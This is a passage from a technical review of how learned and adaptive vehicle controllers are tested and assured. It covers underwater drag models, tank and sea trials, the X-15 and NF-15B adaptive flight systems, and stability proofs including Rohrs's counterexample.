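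The usual drag model is the "equivalent inertia box", which calculates drag on a rectangular block with the same mass and inertia as the vehicle. The model needs no experiments, and *Learning to Swim* used it.

The team built the second model from measurements of the real vehicle. They drove it up to speed along one axis, cut the thrusters, recorded how quickly it slowed down, and fitted a drag coefficient to the curve. They used 60 straight runs and 29 rotations. This procedure, called system identification, treats each axis separately, so it misses effects such as forward motion making the vehicle pitch. The data also came mostly from low speeds.

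For the third model, the team used computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves equations for the water flowing around the hull. One case takes about 100 seconds, far too long for training, so they solved about 270,000 cases in advance and trained two small neural networks to reproduce the results, one for straight motion and one for rotation. These "surrogate drag models" are about 700,000 times faster than CFD. The team added the networks' outputs together, which ignores some interactions between straight motion and rotation, but covering every combination would have taken decades of computing.

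Compared with CFD runs that combined moving and turning, the surrogate's force was wrong by 8.3 newtons on average, the box's by 18.5 and the measured model's by 27.2. The water trials are a fairer test, because this comparison favours the surrogate, which was trained on the same kind of CFD.

In a calm part of Lameshur Bay in the US Virgin Islands, a 26 kg vehicle followed a U-shaped path with three four-metre sides. Each policy made five runs, which gave 15 segments per drag model. The surrogate-trained policy had a 19% lower median tracking error than the box-trained policy, finished the segments 11% sooner and used 31% less control effort. A small current ran nearly parallel to two of the sides, and Roche and colleagues say it biased the measurements.

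All three controllers were learned, so the 19% and 31% gains came from a better simulator. The team did not run a PID controller, so the results don't show an advantage over PID. Five runs in calm water are also too few to reveal rare failures.

The team also tested how much the result depends on the reward weights, which designers usually pick by judgement. In a tank, they ran policies trained with "conservative", "balanced" and "aggressive" sets of weights. A waypoint counted as reached if the vehicle was within 20 cm and 25 degrees of it. The surrogate-trained policies reached the most waypoints with all three sets. The performance of the box-trained policies varied greatly between sets, so a seemingly minor choice of weights could give a team using that model a good or a bad controller.

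### A payload test that simulation got wrong

For assurance, the most useful result in *CORL-AUV* comes from a test with added mass. The team retrained the policies using the best reward weights for each drag model and more domain randomisation, varying the vehicle's volume by ±2% and the offset between its centres of mass and buoyancy by up to 2 cm. They calculated that this range would cover 0.907 kg (two pounds) of added mass. They then attached that mass to the stern and ran the vehicle around a U-shaped path in the tank five times with each policy.

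| Drag model used in training | Reward in simulation with extra randomisation | Waypoints reached with payload |
|---|---|---|
| CFD surrogate | About the same as before | 15 of 15 |
| System identification | About the same as before | 0 of 15 |
| Equivalent inertia box | Nearly half lost | 0 of 15 |

The simulations suggested that the first two policies would cope and the third would not. Their predictions were correct for the surrogate and the box, but the policy trained on measured drag reached no waypoints in the trial, although it had looked fine in its simulator.

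An engineer who had to approve a controller from simulation alone would have approved that policy, and reasonably, since its drag coefficients came from the actual vehicle and its training varied mass and balance. But each policy's reward came from the simulator it had trained in. If that simulator's drag is wrong, the policy learns to exploit the error and still scores well. More randomisation of volume and balance doesn't help, because the error is in the drag, which the designers did not vary.

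Roche and colleagues suspect that the missing coupling between axes is the cause. They conclude that a more accurate model improves the policy and makes the simulator better at predicting whether the policy will transfer. The evidence for the second claim is thin because it comes from three policies, one vehicle and one payload, but one false approval is enough to show that a high simulated reward can't replace a trial.

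The payload may also have been outside the range used in training. Two per cent of the vehicle's volume is about half a litre, which changes the buoyancy by about 5 newtons, whereas a 0.907 kg steel or lead weight pulls down with about 8 newtons in water. Unless the weight was bulky or the team rebalanced the vehicle, the surrogate-trained policy handled a larger change than any it was trained on. That would count in the policy's favour, but it would also mean that the simulations had not tested the condition they seemed to predict.

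Running each policy in the other two simulators would be an easy check. If a policy trained with one drag model fails under another, its success depends on which model is right, and the team knows what to measure before going to sea. Agreement between the simulators would be weaker evidence, because they could all share the same mistake. For example, none of the three drag models includes the changing wake behind the vehicle.

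### Keeping a controller where its simulator is accurate

A trial with a soft robotic fish suggests another way to deal with an inaccurate simulator. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a policy trained in a simulator that takes little compute, in which the force of the water depends only on the fish's present motion and not on earlier flow. The team fitted the simulator's 15 fluid coefficients to experiments. In an outdoor pool, the policy reached fixed targets, recovered from disturbances and followed a moving target without retraining.

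It worked because the team restricted the controller. An unrestricted policy learned to flutter the tail in small, rapid strokes, which such a simulator rewards. The team therefore had the policy set the parameters of an oscillator that could produce only slower, smoother strokes, which kept the fish within the range of motion covered by the experiments. The restriction made the fish somewhat less agile, and the team has not yet measured exactly where the simulator stops being accurate.

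This is consistent with *CORL-AUV*. A policy needs a simulator that is accurate for the motions the vehicle will make, and a team can achieve this by improving the simulator or limiting the motions. Limits are easier to defend in an assurance case, because an engineer can state them and software can enforce them during a mission. A gain-setting network with bounded outputs partly applies this idea, but bounding the gains doesn't by itself keep the vehicle's speed within the range the experiments covered.

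In a 2019 tank test by Knudsen, Nielsen and Schjølberg, a learned position controller for a BlueROV2 also did somewhat worse than in simulation, according to Chaffre and colleagues. The drop was largest in the hardest task, visiting the four corners of a rectangle.

### Learned corrections to a predictive controller

The fairest comparison with PID comes from a tank trial in which learning played a smaller role. In *Gaussian Process-Augmented Model Predictive Contouring Control for 6-DoF Trajectory Tracking*, Dörner, Troni and colleagues (2026) tested three controllers on MOLA, the vehicle that Boré and colleagues had simulated. The PID controller had already been used in several field deployments, and the team says it spent considerably less time tuning the new controllers than it had spent on the PID.

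The new controllers use model predictive control, planning 1.6 seconds ahead and renewing the plan 25 times a second. The team had no measured plant model of MOLA, so it borrowed the BlueROV2's coefficients and added a learned correction:

next state = f(state, command) + g(state, command)

where f is the borrowed model and g the correction. To obtain g, the team drove the vehicle around, compared each measured velocity with the one that f had predicted, and fitted the differences with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a regression method that estimates a value from recorded examples and also gives the uncertainty of the estimate. The controller uses the uncertainty as a safety margin, since it has to stay within a set distance of the planned path, and it reduces that distance when the correction is less certain. The correction stays fixed during a run, so this is not learning in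 operation.

In simulation, correcting all six velocities roughly doubled the errors, because the differences in straight-line motion were mostly sensor noise. Correcting only the three rotations worked well, and the team tested that version in a saltwater tank, where each controller followed a back-and-forth survey pattern five times.

| Survey pattern | Position RMSE | Attitude RMSE | Control energy compared with uncorrected predictive control |
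|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, predictive control | 0.06 m | 0.81° | – |
| Simulation, with learned correction | 0.06 m | 0.55° | Unchanged |
| Tank, PID | 0.033 m | 4.5° | Slightly higher |
| Tank, predictive control | 0.033 m | 3.2° | – |
| Tank, with learned correction | 0.040 m | 2.4° | 28% higher |

In Dörner and colleagues' tests, PID held position as well as the predictive controller without learning, and better than the predictive controller with a learned correction. PID's attitude error was nearly twice that of the learned version, but predictive control alone accounted for more than half of that difference. Dörner and colleagues tested the predictive controller with and without the correction, so readers can separate the effect of learning from that of planning ahead. Chaffre and colleagues' trial does not allow this.

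The correction reduced attitude error by 32% in simulation and by 25% in the tank, so simulation predicted the main benefit fairly well. However, position error and energy use did not change in simulation, while in the tank position error rose by about a fifth and energy use by 28%. Dörner and colleagues attribute the extra energy use to more aggressive commands and expect that a higher penalty on sudden changes would reduce it.

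The vehicle then had to climb in a spiral around an imaginary object with its nose pointed at the centre, as it might when inspecting a wreck. In simulation, the uncorrected predictive controller had an average attitude error of 31 degrees, and the learned correction reduced it to 4.5 degrees. In the tank, both predictive controllers followed the spiral closely, while the PID controller moved in separate stretches from one waypoint to the next. The team gives no error figures for the PID controller here because it was not following the same curve.

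Dörner and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that the PID controller cannot execute the manoeuvre, because the predictive controllers received the whole curve and the PID controller received only a list of waypoints. The PID controller might have done much better with a target that moved smoothly along the spiral, though it would probably have lagged behind because it reacts to errors and doesn't plan ahead. The trial shows that a learned correction can make up for a borrowed plant model. It had no current and no change of payload, so it doesn't test whether the controller would adapt if the vehicle or the water changed during a mission.

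## Flight and surface trials of controllers that adapt in operation

Since the 1960s, pilots have tested adaptive controllers on aircraft whose behaviour changes during flight, and engineers have more recently tried them on boats and small drones. Adaptation sometimes helped in these trials, but it also contributed to the loss of one aircraft and made another harder to fly.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

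The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 14 km, and it climbed, once to 108 km, before gliding to a landing. The pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost nothing to about 90 kilopascals, so the same movement of a control surface could have a violent effect at low altitude and no effect at the top of the climb. Two of the three X-15s had conventional control systems with fixed gains. The third, X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a Honeywell system that adjusted its own gains.

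NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and a simple reference model turned the command into the smooth response that the designers wanted. The system multiplied the difference between this response and the measured rate by a gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. To follow the model as closely as possible, the MH-96 raised its gain until a slight oscillation appeared and tried to hold it there. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule as

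y = |filtered command| − k

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. When y is positive the gain falls, and when y is negative it rises.

The rule doesn't require speed or altitude measurements or accurate aerodynamic data. In most phases of flight, pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain systems. They preferred it in thin air, especially on re-entry, where its high gain damped the aircraft's oscillations before the air forces built up. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the X-15 flyable despite changes to the aircraft's stability that made it impossible to control unassisted.

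However, the gain depended on the size of one filtered signal. Sharp stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise also made this signal larger, so the gain sometimes fell when the pilot needed it. Slack in the control linkage absorbed small movements, so no oscillation built up and the gain drifted too high. The next disturbance large enough to take up the slack then shook the controls.

Saturation was more dangerous. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, so a large pitch command could leave no movement for roll. Large, slow commands could also saturate the electronics, which removed the fast oscillation from the gain computer's input signal. The computer then raised the gain even though the loop was already too sensitive. NASA reports that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

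### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system one minute after launch, and the disturbance lasted nearly three minutes. The nose drifted to the right while Adams carried out his planned manoeuvres. He then took manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, and apparently misread an instrument that he had switched to a different mode. The aircraft went into a spin soon after its peak altitude, which NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* gives as 266,000 feet (81 km).

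After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

The official accident board recommended a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues put less weight on vertigo because they found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They blame managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and they blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not warning the pilot. In their account, the MH-96 produced the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft, although it did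 not start the trouble.

They also conclude that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. He was supposed to do this but seems to have forgotten. A safeguard that depends on an overloaded pilot remembering a switch is weak, and an AUV can't use it because it has no pilot.

The oscillation began 44 seconds after the electrical disturbance ended, so it probably didn't require a faulty component at that moment. NASA credits the system with high reliability over its 65 flights, meaning that its electronics seldom failed in a way the pilot noticed. A system can be reliable in that sense and still have a gain rule that works poorly in a dive after a spin.

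Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by assuming that the electrical disturbance made one tail surface 80% less effective. Their model reproduced the drift, spin and oscillation. A modern adaptive controller, which allows for saturation when it updates its parameters, recovered under the same conditions. They conclude that today's methods would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe, which goes too far. They had no recorded data from the flight against which to check the assumed 80% loss. In their simulation of the accident, the aircraft never recovers from the spin, whereas the real one recovered and then broke up. The simulation shows one way the MH-96 could have failed and one fault the newer design can handle.

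*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss as the first and only fatal accident to an aerospace crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The MH-96 adjusted one gain per axis by a rule that engineers had written by hand, and it learned nothing from data. But learned controllers also infer conditions indirectly, and the inference can go wrong in the same way. A network that infers the current from an AUV's motion might respond to a rope caught on the hull, or a drifting velocity sensor, as if it were a current. Saturation is also a risk underwater, since the thrusters that hold a BlueROV2 Heavy's depth also control its roll and pitch. Investigators could plot the MH-96's three gains and see what each had done, but a network with thousands of weights would be much harder to diagnose.

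### A neural network on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System equipped the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, with a neural network that learned in flight. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft controllable without first working out what had broken.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the larger controller that included the network. As on the X-15, reference models converted the pilot's inputs into a desired response. A simplified aerodynamic model then calculated the control-surface movements that should produce that response, and PID terms corrected the remaining error. If the error stayed large, the network added a correction to the pitch, roll and yaw commands.

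By current standards the network was tiny. It had 7 adjustable weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw, and each output was a weighted sum of signals such as the commands and the errors. Eighty times a second, the software changed each weight by

ΔW = −G · (e · B + L · |e| · W) · Δt

where e is the error signal, B is the input that the weight multiplies, G sets the speed of learning and Δt is 0.0125 seconds. The first term changes the weight in the direction that should reduce the error. The second pulls the weight back towards zero, to stop it from growing indefinitely. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes point out that changing these weights is mathematically equivalent to changing the controller's gains and adding new connections between its axes. The system was therefore close to classical adaptive control, although its designers called it a neural network.

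The team restricted learning by putting fixed limits on the weights and turning learning off when errors were small. To size this "dead zone", they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the threshold at 120% of the errors they observed.

For the main test, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick back then produced half the normal pitching force and a strong roll, with a roll rate higher than the pitch rate. The failure was simulated in that the software could release the surface, but the aircraft did fly with it stuck.

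### Better in pitch, worse in roll

Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold position. They used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 count as satisfactory.

| Left stabilator | Pilot | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2 | – |
| Working | B | 2 | – |
| Stuck at its normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
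| Stuck at its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stuck 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| Stuck 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stuck 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| Stuck 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The ratings show no consistent benefit. Pilot A's rating improved by one point in one condition, while Pilot B's ratings mostly got worse. In two conditions Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and reinforce each other.

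The network had less room to improve handling than the team had expected, because the pilots also adapted. Pilot A rated the first stuck-surface flight 5 and complained that the aircraft was unpredictable in pitch. On a later date, with the same failure and again no help from the network, the rating improved to 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilot had unconsciously begun moving the stick diagonally, which counteracted the unwanted roll. An AUV's autopilot would not have done this, so an adaptive controller could bring a larger benefit on a vehicle without a pilot. The pilot's adaptation also means that the order of the flights affects the comparison.

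With the surface stuck 2 degrees away, adaptation raised the frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly in pitch from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, which Pilot A felt as less sluggishness. Unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30% near that frequency. The response still differed noticeably from the reference model, perhaps because one pitch weight had reached its limit. In separate flights with a simulated destabilising fault in the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, adaptation improved the aircraft's stability margin.

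To find the cause of the roll oscillation, the team took the weights recorded at the end of each flight, held them constant in a linear model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main cause was a pitch weight that had grown to 0.33 and fed roll commands into the pitch axis. This weight reduced one kind of unwanted coupling but distorted the response to roll commands. In the model, changing a roll weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored a normal roll response with no apparent drawback.

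The dead zone, which the team had added for safety, prevented the network from making this change. Formation flying is mostly a pitch task, and the roll errors stayed below the threshold for learning even during the oscillation that the network had caused. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the correction, but it would also have made the network more sensitive to trivial errors.

Once the aircraft had settled, it behaved in almost the same way at all three stuck positions without adaptation, but differently with adaptation because the weights had ended up at different values. Pilot B had no oscillation with the surface 4 degrees away, but that flight was poor evidence about the other two positions. Engineers assuring a controller that learns in operation therefore have to consider what the vehicle did on the way to a condition as well as the condition itself.

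### Limiting what the network could command

The NF-15B's main flight computers had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single processor with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this made the system simpler but riskier. The team therefore assumed that the network might at any moment send a "hardover", a large and sustained command in one direction. The pilots would accept a disturbance of at most 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways, and the loads on the airframe had to stay below 80% of its design limit.

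The first safeguard disengaged the network and returned control to the conventional system when a variable such as speed, angle or acceleration went outside its permitted range. In simulation, it reacted too late. During a pitch hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

The team then built a "floating limiter", which acts on the network's commands before the aircraft responds to them. The limiter places a window around the current command and moves it slowly to keep the command near its centre. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the network requires. A command that keeps changing in one direction reaches the edge and can then move only as fast as the window does. At that point learning stops and a timer starts. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the system disengages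 the network.

A legitimate response to damage can also be large and sudden, so a tight window would disengage the network just when the aircraft needed it. The team let the window drift slowly before a failure and faster during and after one. They could do this because they inserted the failures themselves and could choose settings for each type. A vehicle at sea would first have to detect the failure and then decide how tightly to limit the network.

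The limiter worked well in simulation. The team simulated each test manoeuvre with a hardover at every half-second, one per run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case with faulty canards, the limiter reduced the peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g and kept loads that would have exceeded twice the design limit below the 80% threshold. In another with a stuck stabilator, it reduced the peak from 8.5 g to about 2.5 g. The team flew cases that exceeded the load limit only if further analysis, using recorded pilot inputs, showed that the loads were acceptable.

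In *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, Burken and Larson (2009) report that the floating limiter disengaged the network 14 times. They don't say how often the network was engaged or how many of the 14 commands were dangerous, so the count doesn't show how many interventions were useful and how many were false alarms. Larson and colleagues mention that in a few simulated cases the limiter tripped almost as soon as the network was engaged.

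Burken and Larson say that the project tried to prove stability with Lyapunov methods but that the attempt "was not conclusive", and that verification amounted to limiting the size of the network's signals. Larson and colleagues, however, write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounded tracking errors and weights. Most likely, the proof covers the idealised design and the team could not extend it to the complete system that flew. Even bounded errors would not have ruled out Pilot B's roll oscillation, which stayed small enough to fall inside the dead zone.

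Limiting the network's commands was a sensible way to verify the system, because the team didn't need to predict everything the network might learn in order to show that a bad command wouldn't break the aircraft. Researchers separately designed tools to monitor the learning. But the limiter addresses structural damage and sudden accelerations, and even modest commands can make an aircraft unpleasant or risky to fly. The limiter also has difficulty catching gradual changes. In one simulator test with no failure, several yaw weights kept growing for the whole session. They stayed small and caused only minor disturbances when the pilot disengaged the network, but a day-long AUV mission would give them much more time to grow.

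### Boats that update their control laws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded a more recent attempt at the same problem, called Learning Introspective Control. DARPA's *LINC* describes software that continually compares a vehicle's behaviour with a learned model of the vehicle. If the difference threatens stability or control, the software updates the control law and informs the operator. This goes further than the NF-15B network because the model of the vehicle is itself learned.

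In late 2025, Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company working with MIT, demonstrated its version on uncrewed boats. A 1.5-metre boat had to hold its position relative to a 5-metre one, as ships do when they transfer supplies under way. The team introduced wind, thruster failures and a simulated version of the suction that pulls ships together when they travel side by side. An operator first steered manually, then used either an assisted mode, in which the software compensated for the hazards while the operator steered, or a guided mode, in which the operator chose settings such as speed and position and the software steered.

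| Control mode | Time in the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| Assisted | 82% | 34% |
| Guided | 94% | 61% |

Recovery time is how long the boat took to return to safe operation after a hazard. The 61% figure comes from Aurora's announcement, and the 34% figure comes from the trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology.

The improvements are large, but they don't show what learning contributed. In guided mode a computer took over position-keeping from the operator, and ships have automated that task for decades. A conventional controller with fixed gains and integral action might also have beaten the operator, particularly in steady wind. Learning should matter most when thrusters fail, but the announcement doesn't separate those failures from the other hazards. It also leaves out the number of runs and operators, and the order in which the operators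 tried the three modes. The order could matter a good deal because operators may improve with practice, as Pilot A quickly did when flying a damaged F-15. A run with the same software and its learning switched off would answer most of these questions.

Even in the best result, the boat was outside the safe zone 6% of the time. In an hour-long transfer of supplies, that would be more than three and a half minutes. Whether this is acceptable depends on how far outside the boat goes and how long it stays there each time.

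Aurora Flight Sciences' *Aurora Develops Adaptive Control Architecture for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2023) says that the software recalculates safe operating limits in real time and passes them to the operator. This is more flexible than the NF-15B's preset limits, because a boat that has lost a thruster needs tighter limits than an undamaged one. But errors in the software's model lead to errors in the limits, and the model is least reliable just after something breaks, before the software has had time to correct it. The NF-15B's limiter avoided this problem because its settings didn't depend on what the network learned. The boats were small and carried nobody, so mistakes were more tolerable in the demonstration than they would be on a full-sized supply ship.

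### Quadrotors that adapt without learning in flight

Small quadrotors are cheap to crash and easy to modify, so researchers can test adaptation on many more vehicles. In *RAPTOR* (2025), Eschmann, Albani and Loianno flew a single policy on ten quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, frames and propellers. They first trained a teacher policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained one network of 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. The network has a memory of recent measurements and commands, which lets it adjust to each vehicle within a fraction of a second. The tests included wind, pushes and propeller changes.

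Only the policy's memory changes in flight, so the policy is frozen, like the one that Wen and colleagues trained for the BlueROV2. The memory can still reach values that no test has produced, for instance after a fault unlike anything in training. The results on ten airframes are good evidence that the policy transfers widely, but showing an advantage over PID would require comparing it with PID controllers whose gains were tuned for each airframe.

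An earlier system, *Neural-Fly* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022), did change parameters in flight. Its network learned how wind affects a quadrotor from 12 minutes of flight data. The network then stayed fixed while an adaptive law adjusted a small set of coefficients that weighted its outputs. In a wind tunnel, at wind speeds up to 12.1 metres per second, the system tracked its path more accurately than conventional nonlinear and adaptive controllers, which are more demanding baselines than a human operator or a PID controller with fixed gains. Adjusting only a few coefficients in flight also makes the controller easier to analyse, because adaptive control theory already covers weighted sums of this kind.

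## Stability proofs for controllers that adapt

A flight or tank trial covers only the conditions that the vehicle met. A stability proof can cover every starting state and every sequence of updates, which makes it especially attractive for a controller that changes its own parameters. But the classical proofs for adaptive control rest on assumptions that no physical vehicle fully satisfies. In the early 1980s, researchers at MIT showed that small violations of these assumptions could destabilise a controller that had been proved stable.

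### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A controller is stable around a target if a vehicle that starts close to the target stays close, and asymptotically stable if the vehicle also settles there. Boundedness is a weaker property, which means only that the error never exceeds some limit, and that limit may be large.

Lyapunov's method proves stability without solving the equations of motion. The engineer looks for a function V of the vehicle's state that is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the vehicle can take until it reaches the target.

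Take a neutrally buoyant BlueROV2 that holds depth with proportional and derivative terms only. If e is the depth error and v its rate of change, a suitable function is

V = ½ · m · v² + ½ · Kp · e²

The first part is the vehicle's kinetic energy. The second is the energy in a spring of stiffness Kp, because the proportional term pulls the vehicle back as a spring would. Differentiating V and substituting the equation of motion gives

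dV/dt = −(d + Kd) · v²

so the vehicle loses energy whenever it moves. (At an instant of rest V stops falling, but the spring term immediately sets the vehicle moving again unless it is at the target.) With the values used earlier for this vehicle, a mass of 25.8 kg including added water and a Kp of 20, a start from rest half a metre off gives V = 2.5 joules. Since V can only fall, the error never exceeds 50 cm and the speed never exceeds 0.44 metres per second.

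A vehicle can settle at its target and still hit a rock on the way. Barrier functions deal with this. A barrier function h is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the controller has to keep

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. If a vehicle must stay 50 cm above the seabed, h can be its altitude minus 0.5. With α = 0.2 per second, the vehicle may descend at 0.4 metres per second from an altitude of 2.5 m, at 0.1 from 1 m, and not at all from 0.5 m. A heavy vehicle can't change speed instantly, so a practical h would also subtract the stopping distance. The barrier condition doesn't show that the vehicle ever gets where it is going, so an engineer may need both kinds of function.

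### The classical proof for an adaptive controller

In an adaptive controller the parameters move as well as the vehicle, so V has to include them. The simplest case, which Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, take as their starting point, has one state x, such as forward speed. The plant is dx/dt = a·x + u, where the designer doesn't know a. The reference model, whose state is xm, has the same form with a known negative constant am and a command r. The control law and update rule are

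u = θ · x + r

dθ/dt = −γ · x · e

where e = x − xm is the tracking error and γ sets the speed of learning. If the designer knew a, the ideal parameter would be θ* = am − a. The proof uses

V = ½ · e² + (θ − θ*)² / (2γ)

Differentiating V gives two terms that contain the unknown θ*, and the designer chose the update rule so that they cancel. This leaves dV/dt = am · e², which is never positive, so the error and the parameter stay bounded. A further step shows that the error shrinks to zero for any bounded command. The designer doesn't need to know a, but the parameter doesn't necessarily reach θ* unless the command varies enough to identify it.

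The early MIT rule had no stability proof. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, it could go unstable when there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. They remark that, in hindsight, the rule corresponds to only part of a Lyapunov function, since it accounts for the tracking error but not the parameter error.

The proof also gives a limit on the error, which shrinks as learning gets faster. If e starts at zero and θ starts 4 away from its ideal value, the error can never exceed 4 with γ = 1, or 1 with γ = 16. This limit is a little misleading, because on a vehicle fast learning also responds to noise, delay and everything else that the equation leaves out.

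Larger systems need more assumptions. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, 2010) lists those behind a standard model-reference scheme. The designer must know the sign of the plant's gain, the plant's relative degree (roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect) and an upper limit on its number of poles. The plant must also have no hidden motion that grows while the measured output looks normal. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a similar list for digital controllers, including an exactly known delay, and calls this the ideal case. On an AUV, a thruster wired in reverse violates the sign assumption. Designers also routinely leave the thruster motor's lag out of the plant model, which violates the assumption about relative degree.

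### Rohrs's counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested adaptive controllers designed for the wrong relative degree. Their plant was mostly a first-order system with one pole at −1, but they added two poles near −15 that the controller design left out. These extra poles are well damped and their effects die away about fifteen times faster, so an engineer would normally think it reasonable to ignore them.

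| Command | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| Constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| Constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, gain drifts, then unstable |
| Zero | Constant 3.0 | Output settles with an error, gain drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error. A designer might be able to avoid commands at that frequency. The last two cases are more worrying because nobody can choose the disturbances.

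Drift comes from the update rule, which multiplies the error by another signal and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain the same sine wave, the product contains sin², whose average is one half. The sum and the gain therefore grow steadily, even though the error isn't getting worse. A constant offset has the same effect.

This would be harmless under the one-pole model, which stays stable however much corrective feedback the controller applies. With the two extra poles, the model is stable only for fixed feedback gains below about 17, according to the Routh test, which determines from a polynomial's coefficients whether all its roots have negative real parts. A drifting gain eventually reaches that limit. In the first case in the table, the system failed even earlier, while its gains were still well within the range that is stable for constant gains.

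Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. If a large disturbance destabilises a controller in 20 minutes, one a tenth as large would take about 33 hours. A half-hour sea trial in calm water would therefore show no problem, but a two-day survey could end with the loss of the vehicle. When they tried a plant whose extra dynamics were slower and less damped, it became unstable in about the same time with a disturbance a fifth as large.

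They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. This started what Xargay and colleagues call an "ideological controversy", and much of the later work on adaptive control was a response to it.

### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to limit the parameter, a method called projection. Hussain and colleagues proved that projection keeps all signals bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. The ideal gain in that example has a magnitude of 1, and they set the limit at 16.7, just below where the system becomes unstable. In simulation, with the first command in the table, the gain took 23 minutes to drift to the limit and then stayed there. Without the limit, the system became unstable.

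Bounded behaviour can still be poor. With a constant command of 10, the gain moved into and out of the limiting region about every eight seconds, indefinitely. Choosing the limit also requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the designer left out of the model. In this example, any limit between 1 and 17 works, but this wide range would narrow if the omitted dynamics were slower. The proof covers a plant with one modelled state, which is far simpler than an underwater vehicle.

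Another repair, used in the learning rule of NASA's NF-15B network, pulls the parameters back towards zero. Xargay and colleagues tested it for a small drone with a commercial autopilot in hardware-in-the-loop simulations, in which flight hardware controls a simulated aircraft. They first reproduced the instability. With artificial extra dynamics and turn commands that varied at 1 radian per second, the unrepaired controller suddenly commanded turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second for about 20 seconds, then recovered. At 1.6 radians per second, it became unstable. The autopilot's limits on its commands probably prevented the loss of the simulated drone. With the repair, the drone stayed stable throughout but tracked even slow commands badly.

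In another experiment, the team locked one aileron, a wing surface that controls roll, at −6 degrees. The unrepaired adaptive controller recovered within about 20 seconds and then tracked its reference well. When the aileron started working again, the controller's parameters drifted and the drone became unstable. A test that ended after the successful recovery would not have revealed this. An AUV could face the same sequence if weed jammed a thruster and then came loose. The ordinary autopilot, which does not adapt, also recovered from the locked aileron in about 20 seconds, so adaptation added a risk of instability for little benefit.

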